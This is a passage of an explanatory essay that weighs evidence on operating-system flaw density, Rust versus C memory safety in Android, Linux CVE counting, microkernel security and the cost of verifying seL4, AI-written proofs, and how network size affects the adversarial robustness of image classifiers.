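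When Chou and colleagues ran four of the checkers on Linux and OpenBSD, OpenBSD had the higher defect rate on every one, by factors of 1.2 to 6. A system can therefore have few reported vulnerabilities, as OpenBSD does, and still have a relatively high rate of particular kinds of programming mistake.

### Memory-safety flaws in Android

Android, Google's phone operating system, shows how changing the programming language, rather than the amount of code, can affect vulnerability. Much of Android is written in C and C++, which leave the programmer responsible for using memory correctly. Mistakes such as writing past the end of a block of memory, or using a block after releasing it, are called memory-safety vulnerabilities, and attackers can sometimes exploit them to run their own commands.

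Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these memory errors. The Rust compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions before it can run, tracks which part of the program is responsible for each block of memory and rejects code that could use a block after its release. Rust also checks positions in a list as the program runs, and stops the program if one is out of range. Programmers can still make other mistakes, such as forgetting to check whether a user has permission to open a file.

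Google began prioritizing memory-safe languages for new Android code around 2019 and left most of the old code in place. Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android's security bulletins fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, according to Google's *Memory safe languages in Android 13* (2022). Google (2024) reported 27 for 2024 as of September and projected 36 for the full year, although most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages.

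A decline in searching could produce the same fall, but it should also have reduced other kinds of vulnerability. Google's figures for the memory-safety share of all vulnerabilities make it possible to estimate how many of the others there were:

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all vulnerabilities | Other vulnerabilities (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | 151 |
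| 2024 (projected) | 36 | 24% | 114 |

Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell by 84% while other vulnerabilities increased, so a decline in searching for flaws is unlikely to be the main cause of the fall. Better testing tools and stronger protection for the old C and C++ code may have helped. Google argued in 2022 that these could not explain the whole change, because other projects using the same tools had not seen a similar shift.

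Google attributes the speed of the fall to old code losing its flaws as people find and fix them. If flaws last λ years on average and disappear at a constant rate, the share that remains after *t* years is e^(−t/λ). If the average lifetime is 2.5 years, five-year-old code would retain e^(−2), or about 14%, of its original flaws, and its flaw density would be 7.4 times lower than that of new code. Google gives this factor of 7.4 for flaw lifetimes in Android and the Chromium browser, and a factor of 3.4 for the longer lifetimes in a study of other open-source projects. Developers who stop adding unsafe code can therefore expect flaws to fall quickly without rewriting their existing code.

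These factors come from the formula, not from a count of flaws in five-year-old code. The average lifetime also includes only flaws that somebody found. If other flaws go unnoticed for twenty years, the true average is longer and old code is less safe than the formula implies. Ozment and Schechter found that exponential models like this one did not fit the OpenBSD reports.

The most striking figures compare flaw densities in the two groups of languages. By November 2025 Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, and developers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in it, which they fixed before release. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, therefore estimates a density of 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. For two new components of 2 million lines each, the expected numbers would be:

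- C or C++: 2 × 1,000 = 2,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities
- Rust: 2 × 0.2 = 0.4

An estimate from a single flaw is very uncertain. If such flaws turn up at random, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.005 to 1.1 per million lines, but even the upper end is about 900 times lower than the C and C++ figure. People have also had less time to search newer code. If every line of Rust were only one year old and its flaws had the same 2.5-year average lifetime, people would have found about a third of them. The true density would then be 0.6 per million lines instead of 0.2, a difference far too small to explain the gap.

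The figure for C and C++ is a bigger problem. Google's 2022 account gives a density above one per thousand lines for "many" of Android's C and C++ components, such as media, Bluetooth and short-range wireless (NFC). These components handle files and signals from strangers, so they attract attackers and researchers, and their density may be well above the average for all of Android's C and C++ code. The original OpenBSD code, also in C, had only 8.6 reported vulnerabilities of all kinds per million lines by the end of that study. Compared with that, Rust's advantage would be about 40-fold. Rust's lower density is well supported, but the size of the difference depends heavily on which C code is used for comparison.

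Rust programmers can also mark a section "unsafe" to do things the compiler cannot verify, such as controlling hardware directly. About 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is in such sections. At the density Vander Stoep gives for C and C++, these sections alone would contain about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities, but developers had found only one in all of Android's Rust. Vander Stoep suggests that this is partly because reviewers examine unsafe sections more closely and Rust keeps many of its checks on there.

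### Reporting rules and AI-assisted searching

Since 2024, the number of recorded Linux vulnerabilities has changed for reasons that have little to do with the code. In February of that year, the kernel's developers took over issuing its CVEs, having issued none before. They became the third-largest issuer in 2024 and the largest in 2025, according to kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman, quoted in LWN's *Kroah-Hartman*.

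The Linux kernel CVE team's rules produce high CVE counts. Almost any kernel bug might help an attacker, and it is often unclear at the time of the fix whether it could. The team is therefore "overly cautious" and assigns a CVE to any bug fix it identifies as a potential security issue, according to *CVEs* in the Linux kernel documentation. Many of these entries would count as ordinary defects under a stricter rule. The team also assigns CVEs automatically only once a fix is available, so the total partly measures how much fixing developers have done.

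Other organisations follow different rules, so comparisons between them are unreliable. Linux had the most CVEs on the list for the first half of 2026, with 2,308, ahead of Google with 1,752, Microsoft with 843 and Apple with 284, according to Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That’s a Good Thing* (2026). Kroah-Hartman says that Apple, Microsoft and some others request CVEs only for problems they rate as serious, while open-source projects often have to report everything because they can't know how people will use their code. As a Linux developer, he has an interest in this explanation, but it is consistent with the kernel team's written rules.

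The timing of CVEs can also be misleading. The kernel team issued 432 of them in two days in July 2026. Kroah-Hartman said these were a backlog from six weeks of conferences and holidays, according to noze's *432 Linux kernel CVEs in two days*.

A second jump began in 2026. The rules haven't changed since 2024, so they can't be the cause. Kernel versions 6.9 to 6.19 had about 500 fixed CVEs each, according to figures from Kroah-Hartman in TechSpot (2026). The number rose to about 1,000 for version 7.0 and more than 1,500 for version 7.2. *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (it-daily, 2026) reports that it was approaching 2,000 by 1 September.

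The kernel has about 40 million lines, so the rise from 500 to 1,500 CVEs per version is a rise from about 12 to 38 per million lines. Code growth could explain this only if the kernel had tripled in size within three versions. The main cause was better searching, since AI tools found most of the flaws fixed in the recent versions. The kernel's security team received five to ten reports a day in 2026, up from two or three a week two years earlier.

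TechSpot adds that most of the CVEs are minor or affect obsolete drivers and features that few people still use. This limits what the Android and OpenBSD results show about age. Old code becomes safer when people use it, examine it and fix the flaws they find, but a driver for a rarely used device can keep its flaws for decades. In 2026 the kernel's developers deleted a batch of old drivers and all the code for ISDN, an early digital telephone standard. The deleted code had contained dozens of CVEs.

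## Critical Linux vulnerabilities under a microkernel design

Linux's developers removed the flaws in the ISDN code by deleting the code, which also removed its functions. A microkernel design keeps a driver's functions but takes away most of its privileges, so an attacker who breaks into the driver gains much less. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) estimates how far this design would have reduced the harm from the worst Linux vulnerabilities.

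### Privileged code in the two designs

A processor runs code in one of two modes. In user mode, a program can reach only the memory that the kernel has given it and must request anything else, such as a file, from the kernel. In kernel mode, code can read and change all memory and control every device. A monolithic kernel such as Linux or Windows runs most of the operating system in kernel mode, with no barrier between a printer driver and the code that checks permissions. If a flaw in the printer driver lets attackers run their own instructions, they can read every password and document on the computer. The whole kernel is therefore part of the trusted computing base of every application.

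A microkernel does only a few basic jobs in kernel mode, mainly managing memory and carrying messages between programs. Drivers, file systems and networking run in user mode as separate programs, called servers. When a word processor saves a letter on Linux, it calls the kernel, whose file system code writes the letter to disk. On a microkernel system, it sends a message to a file server, which sends another to the disk driver. Each driver can use its own device and little else, so an attacker who takes over the printer driver can copy or spoil what people print but can't read the disk.

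### Estimates from flaw density

The simplest argument for a small kernel is that, at a typical defect density, fewer lines of code mean fewer defects. Biggs and colleagues cite two estimates of that density by other researchers. One is an average of 6 defects per thousand lines of code, with a best case of 0.5 to 1, and the other is a range of 1 to 3. At 0.5 per thousand lines, Linux, which then had 26 million lines, would contain about 13,000 defects, and Windows, with 60–65 million, would contain about 30,000. At the same density, seL4, a microkernel of about 9,000 lines that Heiser helped to develop, would contain four or five.

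These numbers are very rough. At 6 defects per kLOC, Linux would have 156,000 and seL4 would have 54. The ratio is about 2,900 at any density, because it is the ratio of the kernels' lengths. The calculation assumes that defects are proportional to length, yet the number of defects per line in Linux fell by more than half between 2003 and 2011. Also, no single computer runs all of Linux's code, since much of it is for devices or processors that the computer doesn't have, and many defects are of no use to an attacker.

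seL4 provides a real count to compare with the estimate, because its developers recorded the bugs they found while testing the kernel and proving it correct. Slides from NICTA (2009), the Australian research institute where they worked, list 160 bugs in the 8,700 lines of C code. That is about 18 per kLOC, or 37 times the optimistic density. The code was new, so it probably had more defects than a kernel in use for years, but the difference shows how much such estimates depend on when the bugs are counted.

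### Rating 115 critical CVEs

Biggs and colleagues wanted better evidence than this multiplication, so they collected all 115 Linux CVEs up to late 2017 that were rated "critical". The rating comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which scores each vulnerability from 0 to 10 based on how easy it is to exploit and how much harm it can do. A score of 9 or more is critical.

They then imagined an operating system with all of Linux's functions, built from separate servers on top of seL4. They imagined it running a security-critical application that has no flaws of its own. The application needs a network connection, file storage and a display. It trusts the servers as little as possible, for instance by encrypting and signing everything it sends over the network.

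For each CVE, the researchers asked what an attacker could do to this application. They always assumed the worst outcome that the CVE's description allowed. Two of them rated each CVE independently, and the third decided whenever the two disagreed. Three CVEs had too little information to rate, which left 112:

| Effect of the microkernel design | CVEs | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminated | 33 | 29% | 29% |
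| Eliminated if the microkernel is formally verified | 12 | 11% | 40% |
| Reduced to loss of a service | 19 | 17% | 57% |
| Weakly mitigated | 43 | 38% | 96% |
| Unaffected | 5 | 4% | 100% |

CVE-2015-4001, one of the 33 vulnerabilities that the design eliminates, is in a driver that connects USB devices over Wi-Fi. A subtraction in the driver can give a negative result, which the next step treats as a very large number, so the driver copies far too much data from the network into memory. In Linux, this can crash the kernel or let the attacker run code with full privileges. On the microkernel system, the driver has its own memory and can communicate with little besides the Wi-Fi server, and the application doesn't use the driver.

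CVE-2014-9803 was a flaw in how Linux managed page tables, which record what memory each program may use. Linux on some Nexus phones mishandled a type of page, so a malicious app could gain kernel privileges. A microkernel also has to manage page tables and could contain the same mistake. Biggs and colleagues judged that the flaw would be eliminated only in a kernel mathematically proven to be free of such mistakes.

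The paper's example of loss of a service is CVE-2015-8961, a flaw in the ext4 file system that could expose every file or crash the Linux kernel. On the microkernel system, the attacker would control only the file server. If the application encrypts its files with a key that the file server doesn't have, the attacker can stop the application from reading them but can't learn what they contain. The paper's full list of ratings nevertheless puts this CVE in the weakly mitigated group. This is presumably a mistake, and correcting it would change the totals by one.

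Most of the weakly mitigated cases were attacks on the graphics processor, according to Heiser's *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (2018), a blog post about the study. An attacker who controls the display could show a false login window and collect the password the user types. Such an attack is still serious, but it no longer gives the attacker control of the whole system, so Biggs and colleagues no longer count it as critical.

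CVE-2017-0563 is one of the five critical vulnerabilities that the design doesn't affect. It was in a phone's touchscreen driver, which needs access to a shared connection between the phone's chips. An attacker could use this connection to replace the software that starts the phone, and so take control before any kernel was running.

### Damage from known flaws

The study measures how much damage known flaws could do, not how many flaws a system has. A microkernel design shrinks the privileged part of the system but not necessarily the total amount of code, and the ratings assume that the drivers and file systems contain the same mistakes as Linux's. The results therefore give no information about flaws per line, or about whether programmers make fewer mistakes when they write small servers.

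These figures suggest that critical flaws are spread unevenly. seL4 is about 0.03% as long as Linux, yet 12 of the 112 flaws, or 11%, were in functions that a microkernel must also perform. Linux uses far more than seL4's 9,000 lines for these functions, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Still, removing nearly all the privileged code would not remove nearly all the critical flaws. Biggs and colleagues write in their introduction that 96% of the vulnerabilities would no longer be critical with a microkernel, but this figure includes the 12 whose elimination depends on seL4's proof. With an unverified microkernel, it would be 85%.

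The sample also covers a short period. Of the 115 CVEs, 74 have numbers from 2016 or 2017. The published ratings for the earlier and later cases are quite different:

| Effect | Before 2016 (41 rated CVEs) | 2016–2017 (71 rated CVEs) |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated, including by verification | 18 (44%) | 27 (38%) |
| Reduced to loss of a service | 13 (32%) | 6 (8%) |
| Weakly mitigated | 9 (22%) | 34 (48%) |
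| Unaffected | 1 (2%) | 4 (6%) |

The design eliminates a similar share of flaws in both periods, but the share it either eliminates or reduces to loss of a service falls from 76% to 46%. The overall figure of 57% therefore depends on which flaws people happened to report. Twelve of the thirteen CVE numbers from 2016-8424 to 2016-8436 are in the sample, all with the same rating, and they are probably a batch of reports about one component. Biggs and colleagues give a statistical uncertainty of about nine percentage points, which would be roughly right if all 112 cases were independent, but some are not.

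### The application and the raters

Biggs and colleagues note that their study could mislead if Linux is not typical of monolithic systems, or if critical flaws are not typical of serious ones. They consider both risks low, since Windows and macOS run similar functions in the kernel. Flaws that an attacker can exploit remotely are more likely to be rated critical, so the sample may contain too many network flaws. Because the imaginary application needs the network, this excess would make the microkernel look worse than it should.

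The choice of application matters more. They acknowledge that their imaginary application is a best case and that most existing programs don't protect themselves this way, since on a monolithic system they would gain nothing by it. If a program doesn't encrypt its files, an attacker who controls the file server can read them. Some or all of the 19 cases of lost service would then become weakly mitigated, and the figure of 57% could fall to as low as 40%. Other applications would do better than the imaginary one. A web server with no screen would be safe from the false login window, so many of the 43 weakly mitigated cases would not affect it.

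The ratings also required judgement about a system that doesn't exist, and the three people who made them also wrote the paper. Heiser wrote in the blog post that he had spent about a quarter of a century improving microkernels and getting them into use, and the other two were undergraduate students. The paper doesn't report how often the first two raters agreed. A reader, Mo Li, later asked why one USB flaw, CVE-2016-7912, still threatened the application when the design eliminated another, CVE-2015-4001. Heiser replied that the details were difficult to reconstruct after more than five years. The paper does list the rating of every CVE, so other researchers can check the ratings.

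Heiser's conclusions go further than the data. In the post he called using systems like Linux in security- or safety-critical applications "professional malpractice". A reader objected that no microkernel system could run all the software that firewalls and servers need. Heiser conceded that anyone who wants full Linux compatibility is stuck with Linux, but said a firewall needs only a small part of it.

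A microkernel's security also depends on whether engineers can isolate the servers from each other. Biggs and colleagues rate the risk that they can't as "low to medium", the highest rating on their list, and cite QNX, a microkernel system that has long run in safety-critical products, as evidence that they can. Isolation also depends on the hardware. Many devices can write directly to memory, and according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the driver for such a device must be verified because the device could overwrite the kernel. If an attacker took over an unverified driver for one of these devices, and the computer had no hardware to restrict the device's memory access, the microkernel would not contain the damage.

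*Sculpt OS 26.10 releases* (Holwerda, 2026) describes a desktop system fairly close to the study's hypothetical one. Sculpt OS is built from separate components, has run on its own microkernel since October 2026, and takes many of its drivers from Linux. The study assumed the same situation, in which flawed drivers remain but have fewer privileges.

### Flaws in QNX and Fuchsia

Biggs and colleagues started from flaws in Linux, so they could not count flaws that might exist only in a microkernel system. A real microkernel system, QNX, had a vulnerability that its owner, BlackBerry, disclosed in August 2021 as CVE-2021-22156. It is an arithmetic error in a library function that programs call to reserve memory. The function runs outside the kernel, but every server that uses the library has the same flaw. Isolation then helps less, because an attacker may be able to break into several servers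 in the same way.

Fuchsia is a Google operating system based on a microkernel called Zircon. CVE-2022-0882 let a program read Zircon's log without permission. This flaw was in the microkernel itself, so moving services into user mode could not have prevented it.

The ratings don't imply that a microkernel system would be free of flaws, so neither case contradicts them. Comparing CVE counts for QNX or Fuchsia with those for Linux wouldn't help much, because far more people examine Linux and its developers now assign CVEs very freely. A fair test would need equally thorough searches for flaws in two systems that do the same job.

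### The cost of switching between programs

The usual objection to microkernels is that they are slow. A service request takes two mode switches in a monolithic system, one into the kernel and one back. In a microkernel system, it takes four, plus two switches between programs. Several microkernel projects of the 1980s and 1990s performed poorly, and IBM lost about $2 billion on one of them, Workplace OS.

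Some microkernels pass messages between programs much faster than others. *Why Change the Kernel When You Have seL4?* (Heiser, 2025) compares how long three of them take to send a message and get a reply on the same type of Intel processor. seL4 takes 986 processor cycles, L4Re 2,717 and Zircon 8,157, while the hardware alone takes 790. Heiser then estimates the overhead for a busy system with 61,000 requests a second. If each request needs two round trips of about 1,000 cycles, messaging uses 122 million cycles a second, or 4% of one 3 GHz processor core.

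Not everyone accepts that the performance loss is so small. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 project in which other researchers tried to make a microkernel system as fast as Linux. They moved functions back into the kernel, which grew to 90,000 lines, and combined other services into larger units. These changes give up part of the security benefit, because more code runs with full privileges and a break-in to one service exposes the others in its unit.

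Heiser and colleagues responded by building LionsOS, a system of small, separate components on seL4. Handling one network packet takes 15 switches between programs in LionsOS and 2 in Linux. Heiser estimated that the extra switching would use about 6,000 cycles per packet. At one gigabit per second, about 83,000 packets arrive each second, so the extra switching could take up to 17% of a 3 GHz core. In practice it takes less, because each component processes all its waiting packets before passing control to the next.

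LionsOS nevertheless outperformed Linux and every other system in the comparison on workloads with a lot of switching. Heiser attributes this to LionsOS running less code. Its network driver has about 400 lines, compared with 3,000 for the Linux driver, and its shared network code totals under 1,000 lines, compared with about a million in Linux.

LionsOS achieves this partly by doing less. It is for embedded systems, such as those in cars and aircraft, where designers know in advance which components they need. The 2018 study's security estimate was for a hypothetical system with all of Linux's functions, whereas the speed measurements are for LionsOS. They show that switching need not make a microkernel system slow, but not that a complete replacement for Linux would be as fast. Heiser's group is working on a general-purpose system, Djawula, but it was at an early stage in October 2025.

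### Proving seL4 correct

seL4's developers could prove it correct largely because it is so small. In formal verification, people write a precise specification of what a program should do, and then a mathematical proof that the program always does it. A computer checks every step of the proof. Unlike testing, a proof covers all possible inputs, including those that nobody has thought of.

The seL4 proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification describes what each operation should achieve, an executable specification sets out the steps, and the C code carries them out. The developers proved that the C code behaves as the executable specification allows, and that the executable specification behaves as the abstract one allows. Anything they prove about the abstract specification, which is shorter than the code, therefore holds for the code too. They later used this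 result to prove that the kernel protects the confidentiality and integrity of the programs running on it.

The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly, that the handwritten assembly code, start-up code and cache handling contain no mistakes, and that no device overwrites the kernel. It does not rule out leaks through timing, and it covers only the kernel. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) points out that some of the most complex functions, including much of memory management, lie outside seL4 and so outside the proof. A file server running on seL4 can still have flaws, although the kernel limits the damage they can do.

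Published figures for the effort behind seL4 vary because they include different work. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed the kernel, gives about 25 person-years for designing, writing and verifying it. According to Heiser's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), the verification took 20 person-years, 11 for the proof of seL4 itself and the rest for tools and libraries that other projects can reuse. The proof covers 8,700 lines of C and has about 200,000 lines, 165,000 of them written by hand. Heiser and colleagues put the cost at about $350 per line of code, or roughly $3 million in total.

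### Proof effort and size

In the 2018 post, Heiser wrote that verification effort grows with the square of code size, and that verifying Linux was therefore "completely out of the question". The research behind this claim measured the length of the formal statements to be proved about the code, rather than the size of the code itself. *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) compared the length of 15,018 statements, from seL4 and a public archive of proofs, with the length of their proofs. It found that a statement twice as long typically needs a proof about four times as long.

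Heiser's 2025 post illustrates the difference with a function that sorts a list of numbers. Proving that the output is in order and has the right length is not enough, because a function that ignores the input values and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would also meet those requirements. A full specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. This makes the proof much longer, even though the code is the same.

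The post also gives figures for three systems whose developers wrote their proofs largely by hand:

| System | Lines of code | Lines of specification | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,500 | 4,900 | 165,000 |
| CertiKOS | 6,500 | 1,400 | 95,000 |
| SeKVM | 3,800 | 1,700 | 24,000 |

seL4's specification is 2.9 times as long as SeKVM's, so the square rule predicts that its proof will be 8.3 times as long. The actual ratio is 6.9. CertiKOS doesn't fit the rule, because it has the shortest specification of the three but four times as much proof as SeKVM. Three systems are too few to show whether the rule holds, and Heiser warns against drawing strong conclusions from them.

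If the rule holds, dividing a system into parts reduces the work of verifying it. Let the effort for a specification of length *S* be *cS*². If engineers split the system into *k* equal parts and verify each one separately, the total effort is *k* × *c*(*S*/*k*)² = *cS*²/*k*, so ten parts would need a tenth of the effort. Heiser calls this vastly oversimplified, because engineers would also have to specify how the parts interact and prove that they work together. Splitting also wouldn't help with seL4 itself, where nearly everything is connected to everything else.

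Proving Linux correct in 2018 would have been impractical whether effort grew linearly or quadratically. Linux had 26 million lines of code, about 3,000 times as many as seL4. A proof would take some 33,000 person-years if effort grew only in proportion to code length, or about 100 million if the specification grew in proportion to the code and effort grew with the square of the specification's size.

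Even seL4 takes a lot of work to change. A version that lets critical and less critical programs share a processor safely, which carmakers need, existed by 2018. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, finished proving that version correct in June 2026, so far only for RISC-V processors. In August it completed the security proofs of standard seL4 for 64-bit Arm processors. It is also extending the proofs to systems that run a separate copy of seL4 on each processor core. Some military aircraft and commercial electric cars use seL4, but Heiser and colleagues acknowledge that it is not widely deployed, which they attribute to the difficulty of building on such a minimal kernel.

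### Proofs written by AI

These costs assume that people write the proofs. In April 2025, Heiser saw almost no chance that automatic provers, which search for a proof by themselves, would soon verify anything as complex as seL4. Language models also struggled at first, and *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) uses a theorem from seL4 to show why.

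By October, Anthropic's Claude models had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, according to the company's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The proofs apply to the compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs. They total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The average per library is about 1.5 million lines, nine times as many as people wrote for seL4.

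*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reported in November that AI agents at Google DeepMind had written about 6.5 million lines of proof for the library behind the Signal messaging app. The proofs show, among other things, that the library keeps its initial key exchange secret.

Both projects proved chosen security properties of libraries, which are much shorter than Linux. The seL4 proof shows that the whole kernel follows its specification, which is a stronger result. But if AI can write millions of lines of proof cheaply, the length of a proof is no longer a strong reason to keep a program small.

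People still have to check the specification, because a proof doesn't protect against mistakes in it. The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves, about three times the length of seL4's C code. A computer can't confirm that these lines match what people intended. The old advice to keep protection mechanisms small enough to read may therefore come to apply more to specifications than to programs.

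## Image classifiers and the parameters that robustness requires

Image classifiers are neural networks that give a picture a label such as "cat" or "truck". Very small ones are the hardest to defend against adversarial examples, whereas a small program is easier to read and to prove correct than a large one.

Most of the research uses one narrow kind of attack. The attacker knows every parameter of the network and may alter every pixel of a picture, but only slightly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is a change of 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Researchers report robust accuracy, the share of all test pictures that the network labels correctly under attack. A picture that it mislabels without an attack also counts as a failure.

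### Small networks under adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues developed the usual method of adversarial training in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). For each training picture, the method searches for the permitted alteration that most increases the network's error. The search alters the picture in several small steps, each in the direction that increases the error, and trims any change to a pixel that exceeds the limit. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the altered picture.

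They applied this to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, starting with a tiny network and repeatedly doubling its size. The smallest networks learned to give the same answer for every picture, although ordinary training could have made them accurate. No attack can change the output of a network that always answers "7", but such a network is right only about a tenth of the time. Larger networks learned to recognise digits under attack. The best reached 89% robust accuracy on MNIST, and the best on CIFAR-10 reached 46%.

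Mądry and colleagues explained geometrically why robustness requires a larger network. A straight line might separate two groups of points on a sheet of paper, but an attacker can move each point anywhere within a small square around it. If a point is close to the line, part of its square is on the other side, and the attacker can move the point there. A boundary that protects every point has to pass between the two groups of squares, which may take many bends. A straight line takes two numbers to describe and a line with twenty bends takes about forty, so a small network may not have enough parameters for the boundary it needs.

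Size helps much less without adversarial training. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reported that larger networks were generally more robust after adversarial training, but that medium-sized networks did best among those trained without it. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that widening ordinary networks protected them from attacks that follow the slope of the error, but not from a stronger attack that searches differently. The wider networks had smaller slopes, which made adversarial examples harder for the first kind of attack to find but did not eliminate them.

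Comparisons between different designs give even less evidence that size improves robustness. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested networks that label every pixel of a scene. E-Net, with 1.5 megabytes of parameters, was about as vulnerable to attacks as Dilated-Net, with 513 megabytes.

### The law of robustness

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that, under certain conditions, a robust network must be large. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of a change in a function's output to the change in its input. Suppose a network labels a picture "cat" when its output is positive and "dog" when it is negative, and the output for some picture is 1. If the Lipschitz constant is 2, an attacker must alter the picture by a distance of at least 0.5 to change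 the label. If the constant is 100, a distance of 0.01 may be enough.

For *n* training examples in *d* dimensions and a network with *p* parameters, the theorem gives

Lipschitz constant ≳ √(nd/p),

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the network fits the data. A constant of about 1 therefore needs *p* of order *nd*, whereas merely fitting the examples takes about *n* parameters.

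The theorem applies to networks that fit some of the noise in their data. If 5% of the labels are random mistakes and a network reproduces 99% of the labels, it must have memorised many of the mistakes. The theorem also assumes that a small change in the parameters changes the output only slightly, and that no parameter is enormous. The examples must come from a distribution with "isoperimetry", or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that a function without steep slopes has nearly the same value on almost all the examples. Points spread evenly over a sphere in many dimensions have this property.

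The simplest version of the proof counts functions. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 at random. Isoperimetry implies that if a function with Lipschitz constant *L* takes both values, the rarer one has a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²). The chance that one function fits all *n* labels is then at most about e^(−nd/L²). If the network can represent *N* different functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most about *N* × e^(−nd/L²), which is tiny unless ln *N* is at least about nd/L². With *p* parameters, ln *N* is roughly *p*. A fit therefore requires *p* ≳ nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

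Take 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, so that *nd* is a million, and set all the omitted factors to 1:

| Parameters | Lowest possible Lipschitz constant | Largest distance it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |

For comparison, two random examples on a sphere of radius 1 are about 1.4 apart. Bubeck and Sellke also describe a function with *n*(*d* + 1) parameters, or 1.01 million here, that fits all the examples smoothly, so the estimate can't be too high by much. The function stores every example and puts a gentle bump around each one. It would be useless as a classifier because its output is zero for any picture far from the stored ones.

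A network can meet the law's minimum size and still be easy to attack. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) reports Bombari and colleagues' finding that one simple type of model, called random features, stays non-robust by their measure however many parameters it has. Another type met the law once *p* reached about *nd*.

### Dimensions and noise in real data

The factor of *d* depends on how the data are spread. Bubeck and Sellke noted that a weaker assumption, which allows more extreme values, gives a lower bound of about *n*√*d*/*p*. A smooth fit would then need only *n*√*d* parameters, or 100,000 in the example above. Peter proved that the original bound still holds for such data as long as *p* is not much larger than *n*, but for much larger networks it weakens for some distributions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption and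 gives a bound of about √(n/p) for any data within a limited range, which does not depend on *d*.

The right value of *d* for real pictures is also unclear. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures of 784 pixels each, but handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. Using an effective dimension of 15 to 150, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust network would need 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and was still rising at 3 million. The estimate is closer to these results than the old rule of one parameter per example, but its range is wide, and Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. The theorem concerns training examples and straight-line distance, while the experiments used new pictures and limited the change to each pixel.

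The same reasoning gives an estimate of 10 to 100 billion parameters for robustness on ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs. Robust ImageNet classifiers had 0.1 to 1 billion parameters in 2021, so Bubeck and Sellke suggested that they might be too small.

Developers may be able to avoid the requirement by stopping training before the network starts to memorise noise, since the theorem does not apply then. Copying a large network's behaviour into a small one does not avoid the requirement, because the small network still has too few parameters for a smooth fit.

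### Robust accuracy, compute and data

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, rank classifiers by their robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. An ordinary network with about 36 million parameters labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly without an attack, and 0% under attack. With adversarial training, the larger of two networks does better when the method is the same. These networks are WideResNets, a common design whose name gives the number of layers followed by the width:

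| Method | WideResNet-28-10 (36 million parameters) | WideResNet-70-16 (267 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, extra photographs | 62.76% | 65.87% |
| 2021, synthetic pictures | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| 2023, better synthetic pictures | 67.31% | 70.69% |

Using seven times as many parameters adds about three percentage points, but extra training data can add more. Without the extra photographs, the larger network from 2020 reached 57.14%, nearly nine points less than with them.

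Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 WideResNets to see how robust accuracy grows with compute, the total amount of arithmetic in training. They varied the size of the network, the strength of the training attack, the use of synthetic pictures and several other settings. For the best network at each level of compute, the relationship was roughly

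robust accuracy = 50.86 × compute^0.01.

The formula sets no upper limit on accuracy, but accuracy grows very slowly with compute. Ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, which would raise 60% to about 61.4%. Getting from 60% to 70% would take (70/60)^100, or about 5 million, times as much compute. That number is very uncertain, because an exponent of 0.014 would also round to 0.01 and gives about 60,000.

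Their best network reached a robust accuracy of 60.14%. They also tried to reproduce a published network that had reached 63.58%, but got 59.92%, even after carefully checking their code and settings. This 3.7-point gap is more than twice the gain the formula predicts from ten times the compute, so small differences in training can hide the effect of size.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, separated the effect of parameters from that of data. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures. The basic form of their model is

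L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where *L* is the network's error, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants that they fitted to the results, with adjustments for the quality of the pictures. More parameters shrink the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but *E* remains however large both become.

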